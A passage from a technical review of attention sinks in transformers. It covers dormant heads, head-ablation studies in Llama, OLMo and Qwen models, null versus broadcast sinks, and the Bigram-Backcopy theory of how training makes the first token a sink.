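*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, published in 2026, extends this picture to the whole attention layer by comparing it to a mixture of experts. In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router decides for each token how much each expert contributes. The heads correspond to the experts, and $1 - A_{i1}$ is the factor that scales each head's contribution. Each head's attention to the first token sets this factor, so the model needs no separate router.

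The comparison depends on the first token contributing almost nothing. The study reports that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several models with ordinary attention, and that setting it to exactly zero reduces performance very little. This test leaves the attention weights in place, so attention to the first token still scales down the contribution of the other tokens.

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer usually takes only the current token's residual vector as input and selects a few experts, so the model can skip the others. A head's factor, by contrast, also depends on the keys of earlier tokens, as the apostrophe head illustrates. The model has to compute the head's attention to get the factor, so it saves no computation when the head is dormant.

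The study's own measurements also give some reason to doubt that different inputs activate different heads. To estimate how much a head contributes, the study averages $1 - A_{i1}$ over all tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, some heads had consistently high averages and many others had very low ones. The same was true of a 2-billion-parameter model trained for the study, and in that model the pattern was nearly identical across datasets. The study calls this imbalance head collapse, by analogy with mixture-of-experts models, which can come to rely on the same few experts during training. If heads commonly switched on or off for whole domains, as the head in Llama 2 does for code, the averages should have differed more between datasets.

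Like the sink rate, however, these averages can miss brief activity. In the text that Barbero and colleagues used, 2 of the 17 tokens after BOS follow an apostrophe. Even if the apostrophe head gave BOS no attention at those two tokens and all of its attention at the other 15, its average would be only 0.12, and in most texts it would be lower. The head would count as barely used in every dataset, although it switches reliably. Head collapse is therefore evidence against frequent switching between domains, but not against switching at individual tokens.

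The collapse also depends on how the model was trained. The study added a penalty for unequal use of the heads in a layer and trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters. With the penalty, activity was spread more evenly across heads and varied more between datasets. In models with ordinary attention, the mean score on ten benchmarks rose by 1.28, 0.76 and 1.37 points at the three sizes. The gains are modest, and the results table gives no spread over repeated runs, but they suggest that heads with little activity in a standard model could have learned to do more.

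Heads can also have sinks besides the first token. Guo and colleagues report that dormant heads in Llama 2 tend to have two sinks on prose, the BOS token and the first delimiter, such as a period. A measure based on the first token alone would count attention to the period as activity. The mixture-of-experts study proposes subtracting the attention to all sink-like tokens, which one could identify by their high attention weights and short value vectors. This has to be done separately for different kinds of text, because a delimiter that means little in prose can be important in code.

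### How many heads have a known trigger

Guo and colleagues base their statement that many heads switch with context on three examples from one layer of Llama 2-7B, and they could describe a clear trigger for only one. The apostrophe head is one of 448 heads in Gemma 7B. Gurnee and colleagues identified a neuron that suppresses the GPT-2 head they tested, but not the inputs that activate the neuron.

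Earlier work adds a few more, such as induction heads and BERT's verb–object head, but researchers can still state the triggers of only a very small fraction of heads. Heads with simple rules are overrepresented in that fraction because they are easier to notice and explain. A head that responds to a combination of grammar, topic and position could switch just as sharply without anyone recognizing the pattern.

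The known cases refute the general claim that a head does nothing if it usually attends to the first token, but they are not enough to estimate how many such heads have a function. Many may be useful only on particular inputs, like the apostrophe head, and many others may never be useful.

### What a sample of text can show

A head can be called "dormant" at one token, on average over a kind of text, or on every possible input. Guo and colleagues define dormancy at a single token, and checking it requires only the head's output at that token and the effect of removing the head. Their experiment on Llama 2 shows that the head matters little to the average loss on Wikipedia text, though it may still be active there occasionally. Neither kind of evidence can show that a head is dormant on every input.

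For that, one would have to exclude rare triggers, and the number of tokens required grows quickly. Suppose that a head is active at a fraction $p$ of tokens and that a researcher examines $n$ tokens drawn independently. The probability of seeing no activity at all is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. If the head is inactive on all of a million tokens, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that it is active on at most about 3 tokens in a million. Llama 2's training data had about 2 trillion tokens, so a head at this limit would have been active about 6 million times during training, which could be enough for it to learn a useful function.

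The real uncertainty is larger, because tokens from the same document are not independent. A trigger such as a programming language or a legal formula may occur hundreds of times in one document and never in the next thousand documents, so the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens.

The limit also applies only to the kind of text in the sample. If Guo and colleagues had tested the code head only on Wikipedia, they would have found almost no effect, and testing a hundred times as many articles might not have changed the result. Researchers who don't know what triggers a head can't tell in advance which kinds of text are missing from their sample.

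Proving that a head never switches on would require analyzing the model's weights. This is conceivable in the first layer of a model like Gemma, where each attention score depends only on two tokens and the distance between them, so one could in principle check every combination. In deeper layers, the queries and keys depend on the whole preceding text, and there are far too many possible inputs to check.

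## Which measurements show that a head is inactive

Zero ablation can show whether a head is inactive on a given text, though no experiment can cover every possible text. Testing each of a thousand heads this way is slow, so a faster measurement that predicts the result would be useful. Earlier studies mostly relied on attention to the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared that measurement with eleven others and found that the size of a head's output is usually a better guide. The output also needs interpreting, because a sink can either leave a head with almost no output or make it add the same large vector to many tokens.

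### Twelve ways to score a head

The comparison starts from six scores, each calculated for one head on one input text:

| Score | Sign of possible inactivity |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low |
| Norm of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average norm of all value vectors | Low |
| Norm of the head's output at the last token | Low |
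| Average norm of the head's output over all tokens | Low |

Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention. It is zero when all the attention goes to a single token, wherever that token is, so low entropy also identifies heads with a sink in the middle of the text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not treat very evenly spread attention as a sign of inactivity, because it is common in early layers, which tend to be important.

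The other six scores are the same quantities divided by their average over all heads in the layer. Raw sizes are hard to compare between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value norm of 1.0 can be the highest of any head in the first layer and the lowest in the last. For a layer with $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, the normalized output score of head $h$ is

$$\frac{n_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} n_{h'}}, \qquad n_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert r_i^{h} \rVert,$$

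where $r_i^h$ is the head's weighted average of value vectors at token $i$. A score of 0.1 means that the head's outputs are on average a tenth as long as is typical for its layer.

These norms leave out the output matrix $W_O$. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated their main experiment on three models, this time including $W_O$. On average, they could remove 8.29% of heads, compared with 8.60% without $W_O$, so leaving it out made little difference overall.

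The scores select quite different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set each threshold so that about 10% of heads passed, so two unrelated scores would share about 10% of their selected heads. First-token attention overlapped by less than 19% with every other score except its own normalized version (61%). The low overlap may partly reflect how common sinks are in this model. When many heads give the first token nearly all of their attention, small differences determine which ones rank in the top 10%, and those differences may have little to do with the size of a head's output.

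### Removing heads question by question

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested which score best identifies inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt contained five example questions with answers and was typically about 3,000 tokens long.

For every prompt, they calculated the score of each head and set the outputs of all heads beyond the threshold to zero. A head could therefore be removed for one question and kept for the next, unlike in the pruning studies of 2019. They tried seven thresholds per score, chosen to remove between 0 and about 30% of heads, and compared the results with removing heads at random. The main result is the largest share of heads that they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's:

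| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 1.70% | 18.95% |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.14% | 20.60% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

SFT, DPO and Instruct are versions of OLMo-2-7B after successive stages of fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the two figures in its row correspond to about 88 and 175 heads. In all six models listed, the best other score was the normalized average output norm. That norm came first in eight of the 14 models, and first-token attention came first in three, by at most 1.17 percentage points.

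The 12.18% average is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen on the same questions that produce the result. The advantage still remains with a fixed score. In the three models used to test the effect of $W_O$, the normalized output norm alone allowed 8.60% of heads to be removed on average, compared with 2.64% for first-token attention.

The 4.61% figure depends on how well first-token attention ranks the heads, so it isn't the share of heads that have a sink and are inactive. If the hundred heads with the strongest sinks include one that the model depends on heavily, removing all hundred lowers accuracy, even if the other 99 are inactive. The experiment therefore shows that a strong sink is a poor criterion for choosing heads to remove, but it doesn't measure how many heads with strong sinks the model depends on.

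### Why first-token attention is an unstable criterion

The OLMo 2 models illustrate one weakness of the criterion. To select 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed very different thresholds for first-token attention on three benchmarks, while the thresholds for the normalized output norm were similar:

| Benchmark | First-token attention | Normalized output norm |
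|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.077 | 0.457 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.265 | 0.435 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.109 | 0.473 |

On MMLU, a head needed to give the first token only 7.7% of its attention to rank among the 15% with the strongest sinks. Few heads in this model have a sink on the first token in such long prompts, so most of the heads being ranked lacked the pattern. One reason is that OLMo 2 models also use a sink later in the text. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as a sink instead of the first.

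When heads were selected by first-token attention, their distribution across layers also varied with the benchmark. The selection included more than 60% of the heads in layer 23 on MMLU and more than half of those in layer 3 on PIQA. When heads were selected by output norm, the distribution was similar on all three benchmarks.

The share of heads a model can lose may differ sharply between benchmarks. With heads chosen by first-token attention, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could lose 1.01% of its heads on MMLU but 31.30% on PIQA, while the base version could lose 8.56% on MMLU and none on PIQA. Averaged over all 14 models, the other scores again allowed more heads to be removed than first-token attention did, with 21.38% against 10.01% on PIQA and 14.45% against 6.90% on WinoGrande. However, which score worked best varied more from model to model on these two benchmarks than on MMLU.

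Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the distributions of the scores, yet the share of heads they could remove from OLMo-2-7B on MMLU rose from 8.34% to 18.95% after the first stage. Perhaps removing heads affects the fine-tuned model less, or perhaps seven thresholds are too few to measure the share precisely. Either way, the share depends on how the model performs on a particular test with heads removed, so it should not be treated as a fixed property of the model.

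### What the ablations leave open

MMLU tests only one kind of behavior. The model processes each question once, and the evaluation compares the probabilities of the four answers. A head that helps with spelling, long quotations or computer code could be removed without changing the score. A drop of one percentage point would mean about 140 more wrong answers, so a head that matters for a few dozen questions would go unnoticed. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues expect free text generation to be a harder test, because one wrongly removed head could cause an error that affects everything the model writes afterwards.

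The method also treats each head as on or off for a whole prompt. A head like Gemma's apostrophe head, which adds a lot at two tokens and very little elsewhere, has a low average output norm, so the procedure would remove it at all tokens, including those two. If accuracy did not drop, the result would show that the model could answer the questions without the head, even though it had been active.

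Removing many heads together can reveal redundancy that removing them one by one misses. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one does no harm, so both appear inactive, but removing both does harm. If a whole group can be removed without harm, then its heads aren't dispensable only because of each other. Heads outside the group could still be compensating for those inside it, which the experiment did not test. Compensation is a less likely explanation for heads with tiny outputs than for heads with large ones, because there is little to replace.

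Barbero and colleagues found a strong sink in 46% of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 17% of the heads without lowering accuracy by more than 1%. These figures do not show that the remaining 29% are active heads with sinks, because the first counts heads by their average attention on one set of prompts, and the second counts heads that the model can lose together on another set. The ablations also stopped at about 30% of heads, so they could not have confirmed a figure of 46%. Some of the removable heads also have no sink on the first token. One example with very small outputs has its sink on the second token, and another divides its attention between two sinks.

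### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks by their value vectors. A null sink has a value vector close to zero, so attending to it has almost no effect. Fesser and colleagues call this mechanism "adaptive NOP", after the processor instruction that does nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary size, which the head adds to every token that attends to it.

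For null sinks, they prove a bound on the length of the value vector. Let $s$ be the sink, and suppose that every token in some set gives it a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, so that at most $\varepsilon$ is left for all other tokens. Let $\delta$ be the largest output norm of the head at any token in the set, and let $V$ be the norm of the longest value vector in the text. Then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

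The proof uses the triangle inequality. The output at token $i$ is $A_{is} v_s$ plus a remainder from the other tokens, whose norm is at most $\varepsilon V$. The sink's own contribution therefore can't be longer than $\delta + \varepsilon V$. Since its weight is at least $1-\varepsilon$, dividing by $1-\varepsilon$ gives the bound. (All vectors have to be measured either before or after multiplication by $W_O$.)

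Suppose a head gives its sink at least 0.95 of the attention, its longest value vector has norm 2, and the norm of its output never exceeds 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $V = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the norm of the sink's value vector is $(0.1 + 0.1)/0.95 \approx 0.21$, about a tenth of the longest vector's norm. A head with attention this concentrated can't keep its output small by having long value vectors cancel, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a long sink vector.

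The bound is weaker when attention is spread more widely. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and the other numbers unchanged, it rises to 1.0. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it is 2.2, which rules nothing out because no value vector is longer than 2. The bound is therefore useful only for heads with strong sinks and small outputs at the same tokens.

Broadcast sinks leave a different trace. If every token gives nearly all of its attention to the same sink, the head's output at token $i$ is approximately $A_{is} v_s$. The outputs are all multiples of one vector, so the matrix that contains them as rows has a rank of approximately one. To measure this, Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of the output matrix, which describe how strongly it extends in different directions, then

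$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank of a head's outputs equals 1 when all outputs lie along one direction and 64 when they extend equally in 64 directions. A low stable rank isn't enough to identify a broadcast sink, because it doesn't depend on how long the outputs are. The sink's value vector must also be of ordinary size. A low stable rank also doesn't mean that the tokens become alike, because a head that adds exactly the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them unchanged.

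### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on tasks that require one mechanism or the other. In the no-op task, a single attention head received random vectors. If a vector had a positive component along a fixed direction, the head had to output zero. Otherwise it had to reproduce the vector, so a head that was always inactive or always active would fail.

In every run, the head learned to use a sink whose value vector was close to zero, instead of longer vectors that cancel. The sink formed fastest when about half of the tokens required a zero output, but it also formed when the share was 10% or 90%. It formed even when the head only had to reduce its output, rather than bring it to zero.

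In the broadcast task, a model with two attention layers had to find the token whose vector had the largest component along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of that vector to every token. This source token was in a different place in each example, and the model learned to attend to it. Its value vector was about as long as those of other tokens, and the outputs of the layer that did the broadcasting had a stable rank of about one.

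They then changed either the sink's value vector or the attention it received and measured the squared error on each task. The no-op results come from a variant in which the model has a dedicated token that it can use as a sink. Tokens that required silence gave it 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. After multiplication by $W_O$, its value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. For the broadcast task, the table shows changes to the second layer:

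| Change to the sink | Error on no-op task | Error on broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Value vector set to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Replaced by the sink's value vector from another example | 0.019 | 1.949 |
| Replaced by an ordinary value vector from another example | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Attention to the sink removed and shared among other tokens | 0.144 | 2.269 |

Setting the null sink's value vector to zero did no harm, but when Fesser and colleagues forced the tokens to attend elsewhere, the head added unwanted vectors and the error rose almost eightfold. Zeroing a sink's value vector is therefore very different from removing access to the sink, and a head can depend on a sink that contributes nothing.

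In the broadcast task, the second layer's sink carried the information being broadcast, while the first layer's sink was important to the calculation but didn't directly carry that information. Replacing the second layer's sink vector with the one from another example made the model broadcast that example's vector, and the error measured against that example's answer fell from 1.914 to 0.230. An ordinary vector from the same example had no such effect. In the first layer, zeroing the sink's value vector did even more damage (an error of 4.365), but exchanging it between examples transferred almost nothing.

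### Evidence from trained vision models

Fesser and colleagues found both types of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Such a model treats each patch of an image as a token and adds a class token that often holds a summary of the image. For each sink they detected, the researchers compared the norm of its value vector with the norms of other tokens' value vectors and calculated the stable rank of the head's outputs.

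The sinks formed two groups. In early and middle layers, many had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected of null sinks. In deeper layers, another group had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank of approximately one, as expected of broadcast sinks. OpenAI's CLIP model had both groups too. In DINOv2-G with registers, which are extra tokens without image content, most sinks moved to the registers and fell into the same two groups.

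Interventions supported this classification. For null sinks, zeroing the value vector or replacing it with the one from another image hardly changed the model's final patch representations. Inserting an ordinary value vector or blocking attention to the sink changed them considerably more. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value vector or blocking attention changed these representations substantially. These tests measured only changes in the model's internal representations, so they don't show how much worse the model became at any task.

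Unexpectedly, replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with the average sink vector for that head, or with a sink vector from another image, changed the representations much less than replacing it with an ordinary vector. The tested heads therefore appear to add largely the same vector for every image. These sinks act more like a constant that later layers rely on, whereas the term "broadcast" suggests that they distribute information about the image, as in the toy task.

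The classification also depends on the thresholds. In a vision model they trained, Fesser and colleagues classified sinks as null if their value vectors were at most 0.2 times the usual length and as broadcast if they were at least 0.5 times the usual length. With an unmodified architecture, the model had 0.45 sinks per image, of which 0.25 were null, 0.09 were broadcast, and the rest, about a quarter, fell between the two. They counted a sink only if 90% of tokens gave it at least half of their attention. When they required this of all tokens, the number of null sinks dropped to 0.02 per image.

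### What the first token can broadcast in a language model

All of this evidence comes from vision transformers, where every token can attend to the whole image. A sink there can collect information from many patches and pass it to all the others. In a language model, the causal mask stops the first token from attending to later tokens, so a fixed BOS token can broadcast only a constant vector.

A head can still convey information with such a constant vector by varying how much of it each token receives. If some tokens give the BOS token a weight of 0.9 and others 0.1, later layers could use the difference to tell the two groups apart. That information comes from the tokens that attend, not from BOS. The results for DINOv2-G suggest that the constant vector can also matter by itself, as a kind of bias.

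Zhu and colleagues found that the internal state of the BOS token in two vision-language models, which take images and text, was nearly the same for all inputs. When they lifted the mask for BOS, its state differed enough between inputs that they could use it to pick out the right one from 500 in up to 68% of cases in one model and 97% in the other, compared with 0.2% by chance.

The altered token also received less attention in later layers, by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. This is consistent with heads using BOS because it is empty. But lifting the mask also changes the token's key, which could reduce the attention it receives whether or not the heads use its content.

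### Claims that sinks carry content

Several researchers argue that sinks in language models do more than absorb attention. Their evidence mostly concerns sinks at later tokens, which can collect information from the text before them. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a mechanism called "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens that follow it. The head then adds the sink's value vector to those tokens as a tag, and later layers use the tag to find the tokens again.

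A constructed model with two attention layers shows that attention to a separator can tag tokens for a later layer. The model calculates the average of the numbers after the separator. Because of the causal mask, only these numbers can attend to the separator. In the first layer, they give it nearly all of their attention and receive a large value in one coordinate. The second layer attends equally to the tokens with this value and ignores the rest, which produces the average. The separator's value vector is constant and contains no information about the numbers, but receiving it marks which tokens to average.

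A similar pattern appears in Phi-3 Medium, a trained language model. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs formed two clusters according to which sink the tokens had attended to. The clusters were still visible in layer 17. If the sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, the clusters in layer 3 follow from the averaging formula, because tokens that attend to the same sink receive nearly the same vector. The clusters in layer 17 show that the tags remain in the residual stream, but not that later layers use them. Testing that would require removing or exchanging the tags and measuring how the model's predictions change.

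Zhang, Khan and Papyan tested the mechanism indirectly by compressing the model to half its size with three different methods. One method preserved the parts of the weight matrices that produce sinks, and the other two lost some of the sinks. All three compressed models performed similarly on MMLU without examples in the prompt. With up to five examples, the model that kept its sinks gained more than the others, as one would expect if tags help to separate the examples. But the methods differ in many other ways that could affect how well a model learns from examples.

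Zhang, Khan and Papyan also argue that a head should not need several sinks just to stay inactive. But one of the heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues illustrate has two sinks and very small outputs, so a second sink is not enough to show that a head is tagging tokens. Zhang, Khan and Papyan suggest that earlier accounts are right about the sink on the first token and that their own mechanism applies to sinks on later tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, likewise describes sinks that differ fundamentally from the usual kind at the BOS token.

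The later conference version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, trains simple classifiers on the tags and finds that the tags contain information such as whether a statement is true. This is stronger evidence of content than the clusters, although a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains a classifier to detect false output from only the attention that sinks receive, and reports that it relies mainly on sinks with long value vectors. Broadcast sinks are therefore useful for prediction, but the information could lie in how much attention they receive.

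Work on vision-language models gives more direct evidence, and most of it supports the opposite conclusion. Some image tokens in these models attract a large share of attention whatever the question. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* that the keys of such tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. They edited the keys to remove this similarity and left the value vectors unchanged. In the four models that had strong image sinks and no limit on how far back a token can attend, the attention returned to the text sink. Accuracy on questions about small image details changed by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed, so these image sinks behave like null sinks.

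The exception was Gemma-4. In most of its layers, tokens can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens serve as sinks instead, but they have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues shrank the images to bring the text sink within range, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text. They interpret the image sinks as substitutes for the text sink, although the image sinks contribute far more to the output. It is unclear whether the model needs this contribution, because the key edit that worked in other models left most of the attention on Gemma-4's sinks in place.

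The image encoder that supplies such a model with image tokens can also have sinks. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) describes a training method that helps the language model make better use of them. An encoder without a causal mask can store information about the whole image in a sink, so these sinks plausibly carry content, but that is not evidence that the first token of a text does too.

### The order of checks for a single head

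Measurements that require only one pass through the model are a sensible first step for a single head, because they indicate which ablations will be informative.

1. **Attention at each token.** Record the attention weights on several kinds of text, including long and short ones, and look for sinks at every position. Tokens at which the head attends elsewhere may be triggers, so examine them separately.

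2. **The sink's value vector.** Compare the norm of $W_O v_s$ with the average for other tokens in the same head. A ratio below about 0.2 suggests a null sink, and a ratio above about 0.5 suggests that the head adds a substantial vector when it attends to the sink. Anything in between needs to be settled by ablation.

3. **The head's output.** Measure the output norm at each token and compare it with those of other heads in the layer. Keep the largest values as well as the average. If the sink has an ordinary value vector, also calculate the stable rank of the outputs. A result near 1 means that the tokens receive nearly the same vector.

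4. **Zero ablation.** Set the output to zero at the tokens where the head appears inactive, and in a second run at those where it appears active. Measure the loss at the affected token and at later ones, because other heads can carry a change forward. If the first run does no measurable harm, the head is inactive at those tokens. If the second run does harm, the same head is also useful.

5. **Replacement.** If zero ablation does harm, replace the output with its average over many texts. If the harm disappears, the model probably needed a constant rather than information about the text. For a sink at a later token, exchange its value vector between two texts to see whether it carries content. This exchange is pointless with a fixed BOS token.

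6. **Joint removal and other tasks.** Remove the head together with others that have similar outputs, in case they compensate for each other. Then repeat the test on other kinds of text and while the model generates its own. A head that passes can be called inactive on the texts and tasks tested, which should be named along with the result.

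## How training turns the first token into a place for unused attention

Many heads in trained models give the first token a high attention weight and a short value vector. The causal mask lets every later token attend to the first, but the matrices that produce queries, keys and value vectors start out random, so this combination has to develop during training. Guo and colleagues argue that the two properties reinforce each other, using a task small enough to analyze mathematically. Pretraining experiments on small language models and a proof published in 2026 help show how far their argument extends.

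### The Bigram-Backcopy task

The term "trigger token" comes from a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence is 256 tokens long and begins with a BOS token, and the vocabulary has 64 characters. The triggers are "t", "e" and the space. After a trigger, the next token is a copy of the token before the trigger. After any other character, the next token is drawn at random, with fixed odds that depend only on the current character. Guo and colleagues estimated these odds from a small collection of Shakespeare's text.

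A sequence could begin with BOS, s, h, e, h, a, t, a, r:

| Current token | Next token | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| s | h | Random draw with the odds for "s" |
| h | e | Random draw with the odds for "h" |
| e (trigger) | h | Copy of the token before "e" |
| h | a | Random draw with the odds for "h" |
| a | t | Random draw with the odds for "a" |
| t (trigger) | a | Copy of the token before "t" |
| a | r | Random draw with the odds for "a" |

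The probabilities of the random draws depend only on the current character, so an MLP layer can learn them. Copying requires information from an earlier token, which only an attention head can supply. Researchers therefore know in advance where a head is useful in this task, whereas in a language model they have to find out.

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and one MLP layer until its predictions were nearly optimal. The head attended to the preceding token at triggers and mostly to BOS at other tokens. BOS had the shortest value vector in the sequence. Guo and colleagues call an unusually short value vector at a sink a value-state drain.

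Setting each layer's output to zero in turn showed that the head does the copying after triggers, while the MLP layer predicts what follows ordinary characters. Without the head, predictions after triggers became worse than random guesses, but the loss at ordinary characters did not change. Without the MLP layer, predictions after ordinary characters became almost random, though copying still worked much better than chance.

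In some attention maps, triggers also served as sinks. The task allows this because, except possibly at the start of a sequence, a trigger never follows another trigger, so the model never has to copy one and can give triggers short value vectors too.

### How attention and the value vector reinforce each other

The loss on both parts of the task came close to its minimum within about 1,000 training steps, but the attention score of BOS kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long afterwards. To explain this, Guo and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which the MLP layer already predicts the next token perfectly after ordinary characters. The head's output is added directly to the scores of the 64 possible next tokens, so at ordinary characters it can only make the predictions worse.

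Let $s$ be the score that an ordinary character gives BOS, and $v_1$ the value vector of BOS. The other $n$ tokens all have a score of zero, and $u$ is the sum of their value vectors. The head's output is then

$$r = \frac{e^{s}\, v_1 + u}{e^{s} + n}.$$

Adding the same number to the scores of all 64 possible next tokens leaves their probabilities unchanged, so $r$ is harmless if all its entries are equal.

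Suppose first that $v_1$ is zero, or that its entries are all equal. Only the term $u/(e^s+n)$ disturbs the predictions, and it shrinks as $s$ rises. Training therefore raises $s$, but more and more slowly. Once $s$ is large, the disturbance is roughly proportional to $e^{-s}$, and the excess loss is roughly proportional to its square. The slope of the loss, which sets the speed of training, falls at the same rate:

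$$\frac{ds}{dt} \approx c\, e^{-2s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{constant}.$$

This is the first part of their Theorem 2. Training for 100 times as long raises $s$ by about 2.3 and reduces the attention left for other tokens roughly tenfold. The score doesn't settle at any value, which is why it keeps rising when the loss can barely fall any further.

In the second part of the theorem, $s$ is instead fixed at a high value and training changes $v_1$. Nearly all the attention goes to BOS, so differences between the entries of $v_1$ strongly affect the predictions. Training removes these differences but leaves their average unchanged, because the average has no effect on the loss. If $v_1$ started out random, its length falls by a factor of about the square root of the vocabulary size, which is 8 for a vocabulary of 64 characters.

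Together, these two effects are called mutual reinforcement. A short value vector makes BOS a safe target for unused attention, so training raises its attention score. The extra attention makes whatever remains in the value vector more harmful, so training shrinks the vector further, which makes BOS an even safer target.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

Theorem 2 describes a late stage of training. It assumes that the head already attends to the right token at triggers and that the MLP layer has learned the odds for ordinary characters. The simplified model leaves out layer normalization (the rescaling of residual vectors before each layer), and the theorem ignores the loss at triggers. The theorem also replaces the Adam optimizer, which Guo and colleagues used for most of their experiments, with plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Most importantly, each of the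 first two parts holds one quantity fixed while the other changes, so the theorem proves both halves of the mechanism but not that together they lead to a strong sink.

The third part identifies states in which both quantities can stay constant. All ordinary characters give BOS the same score $s$, and its value vector is

$$v_1 = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-s}\, u,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $c$ is any number. Substituting this into the formula for $r$ cancels $u$ and leaves a vector with equal entries, so the loss is at its minimum. This works for every value of $s$. At $s = 0$, BOS receives no more attention than any other token, and a long value vector cancels the contributions of the rest. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their stable state therefore does not require a strong sink, and add that trained models nevertheless tend to end up with a large $s$.

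This gap probably arises because the theorem assumes that each character occurs a fixed number of times, so $u$ is always the same and one value vector can cancel it. In real sequences, $u$ depends on the text, but BOS has the same value vector in every sequence. A vector that cancels $u$ for a text with many a's and few o's does not cancel it for a text with few a's and many o's. A high score for BOS reduces the contribution of the other tokens whatever they are, so it should have an advantage when the counts vary, although the theorem does not cover that case.

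The theorem also holds the value vectors of ordinary characters fixed, which is reasonable because the head's copying depends on them. Guo and colleagues expect the mechanism wherever the model predicts well without the head on the current input but the head depends on the value vectors of ordinary tokens on other inputs. If a head were useless on every input, training could shrink all of its value vectors, and no sink would be necessary. On this account, a sink forms because the head is useful on some inputs, which is nearly the opposite of the original view that such heads do nothing.

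The experiments partly match the theorem. In the full one-layer model, the score of BOS relative to other tokens grew roughly with the logarithm of training time between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. It then rose faster before leveling off at about 100,000 steps, and the theorem predicts neither change. In a version of the simplified model with a trainable MLP layer, the value vector of BOS became a sizable constant instead of converging to zero. Training presumably leaves this constant in place because the MLP layer can compensate for it. The researchers reproduced the value-state drain only after adding another trainable matrix. Whether training produces a null sink or a sink that adds a constant may therefore depend on details of the rest of the network.

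The toy task does not fully explain why the sink is at the first position. When Guo and colleagues removed the BOS token, triggers and delimiters became sinks instead of the first character. The language model OLMo-7B also has no BOS token, yet its first token is almost always a sink. It was still a sink when they shuffled the words of a short text so that it began with a word that does not normally start a sentence. Mutual reinforcement explains why a fixed, empty token is a good target, but an ordinary word in first position needs a further explanation.

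### Replacing softmax or the optimizer

If the rise in attention depends on the weights having to sum to 1, it should disappear when that constraint is removed. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a token can give zero attention to everything. On the Bigram-Backcopy task, the altered model reached the lowest possible loss on both parts after 200 steps. The score of BOS did not rise, and its value vector did not shrink.

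This confirms a prediction of the theory, but it doesn't show that mutual reinforcement is the cause. The same prediction follows from any explanation in which a sink absorbs attention that softmax forces a head to assign. Gu and colleagues similarly found no sinks in language models of up to 1 billion parameters when they used sigmoid attention without normalization.

Sink tokens also have residual vectors with very large norms, and the choice of optimizer affects this. In the toy task, this peak in the norm appears only in models with at least three layers, although a single layer is enough for a sink. With Adam, the norm of the BOS token's residual vector grew linearly during training. When Guo and colleagues switched to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the sink remained but the peak disappeared. With ReLU attention, neither the sink nor the peak formed.

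They propose an explanation based on layer normalization. The larger a residual vector already is in one direction, the less a further increase changes its direction, which is all that remains after rescaling. The gradient that drives the growth therefore shrinks quickly. If $m$ is the size of the vector in the relevant direction, their simplified model limits the gradient to the order of

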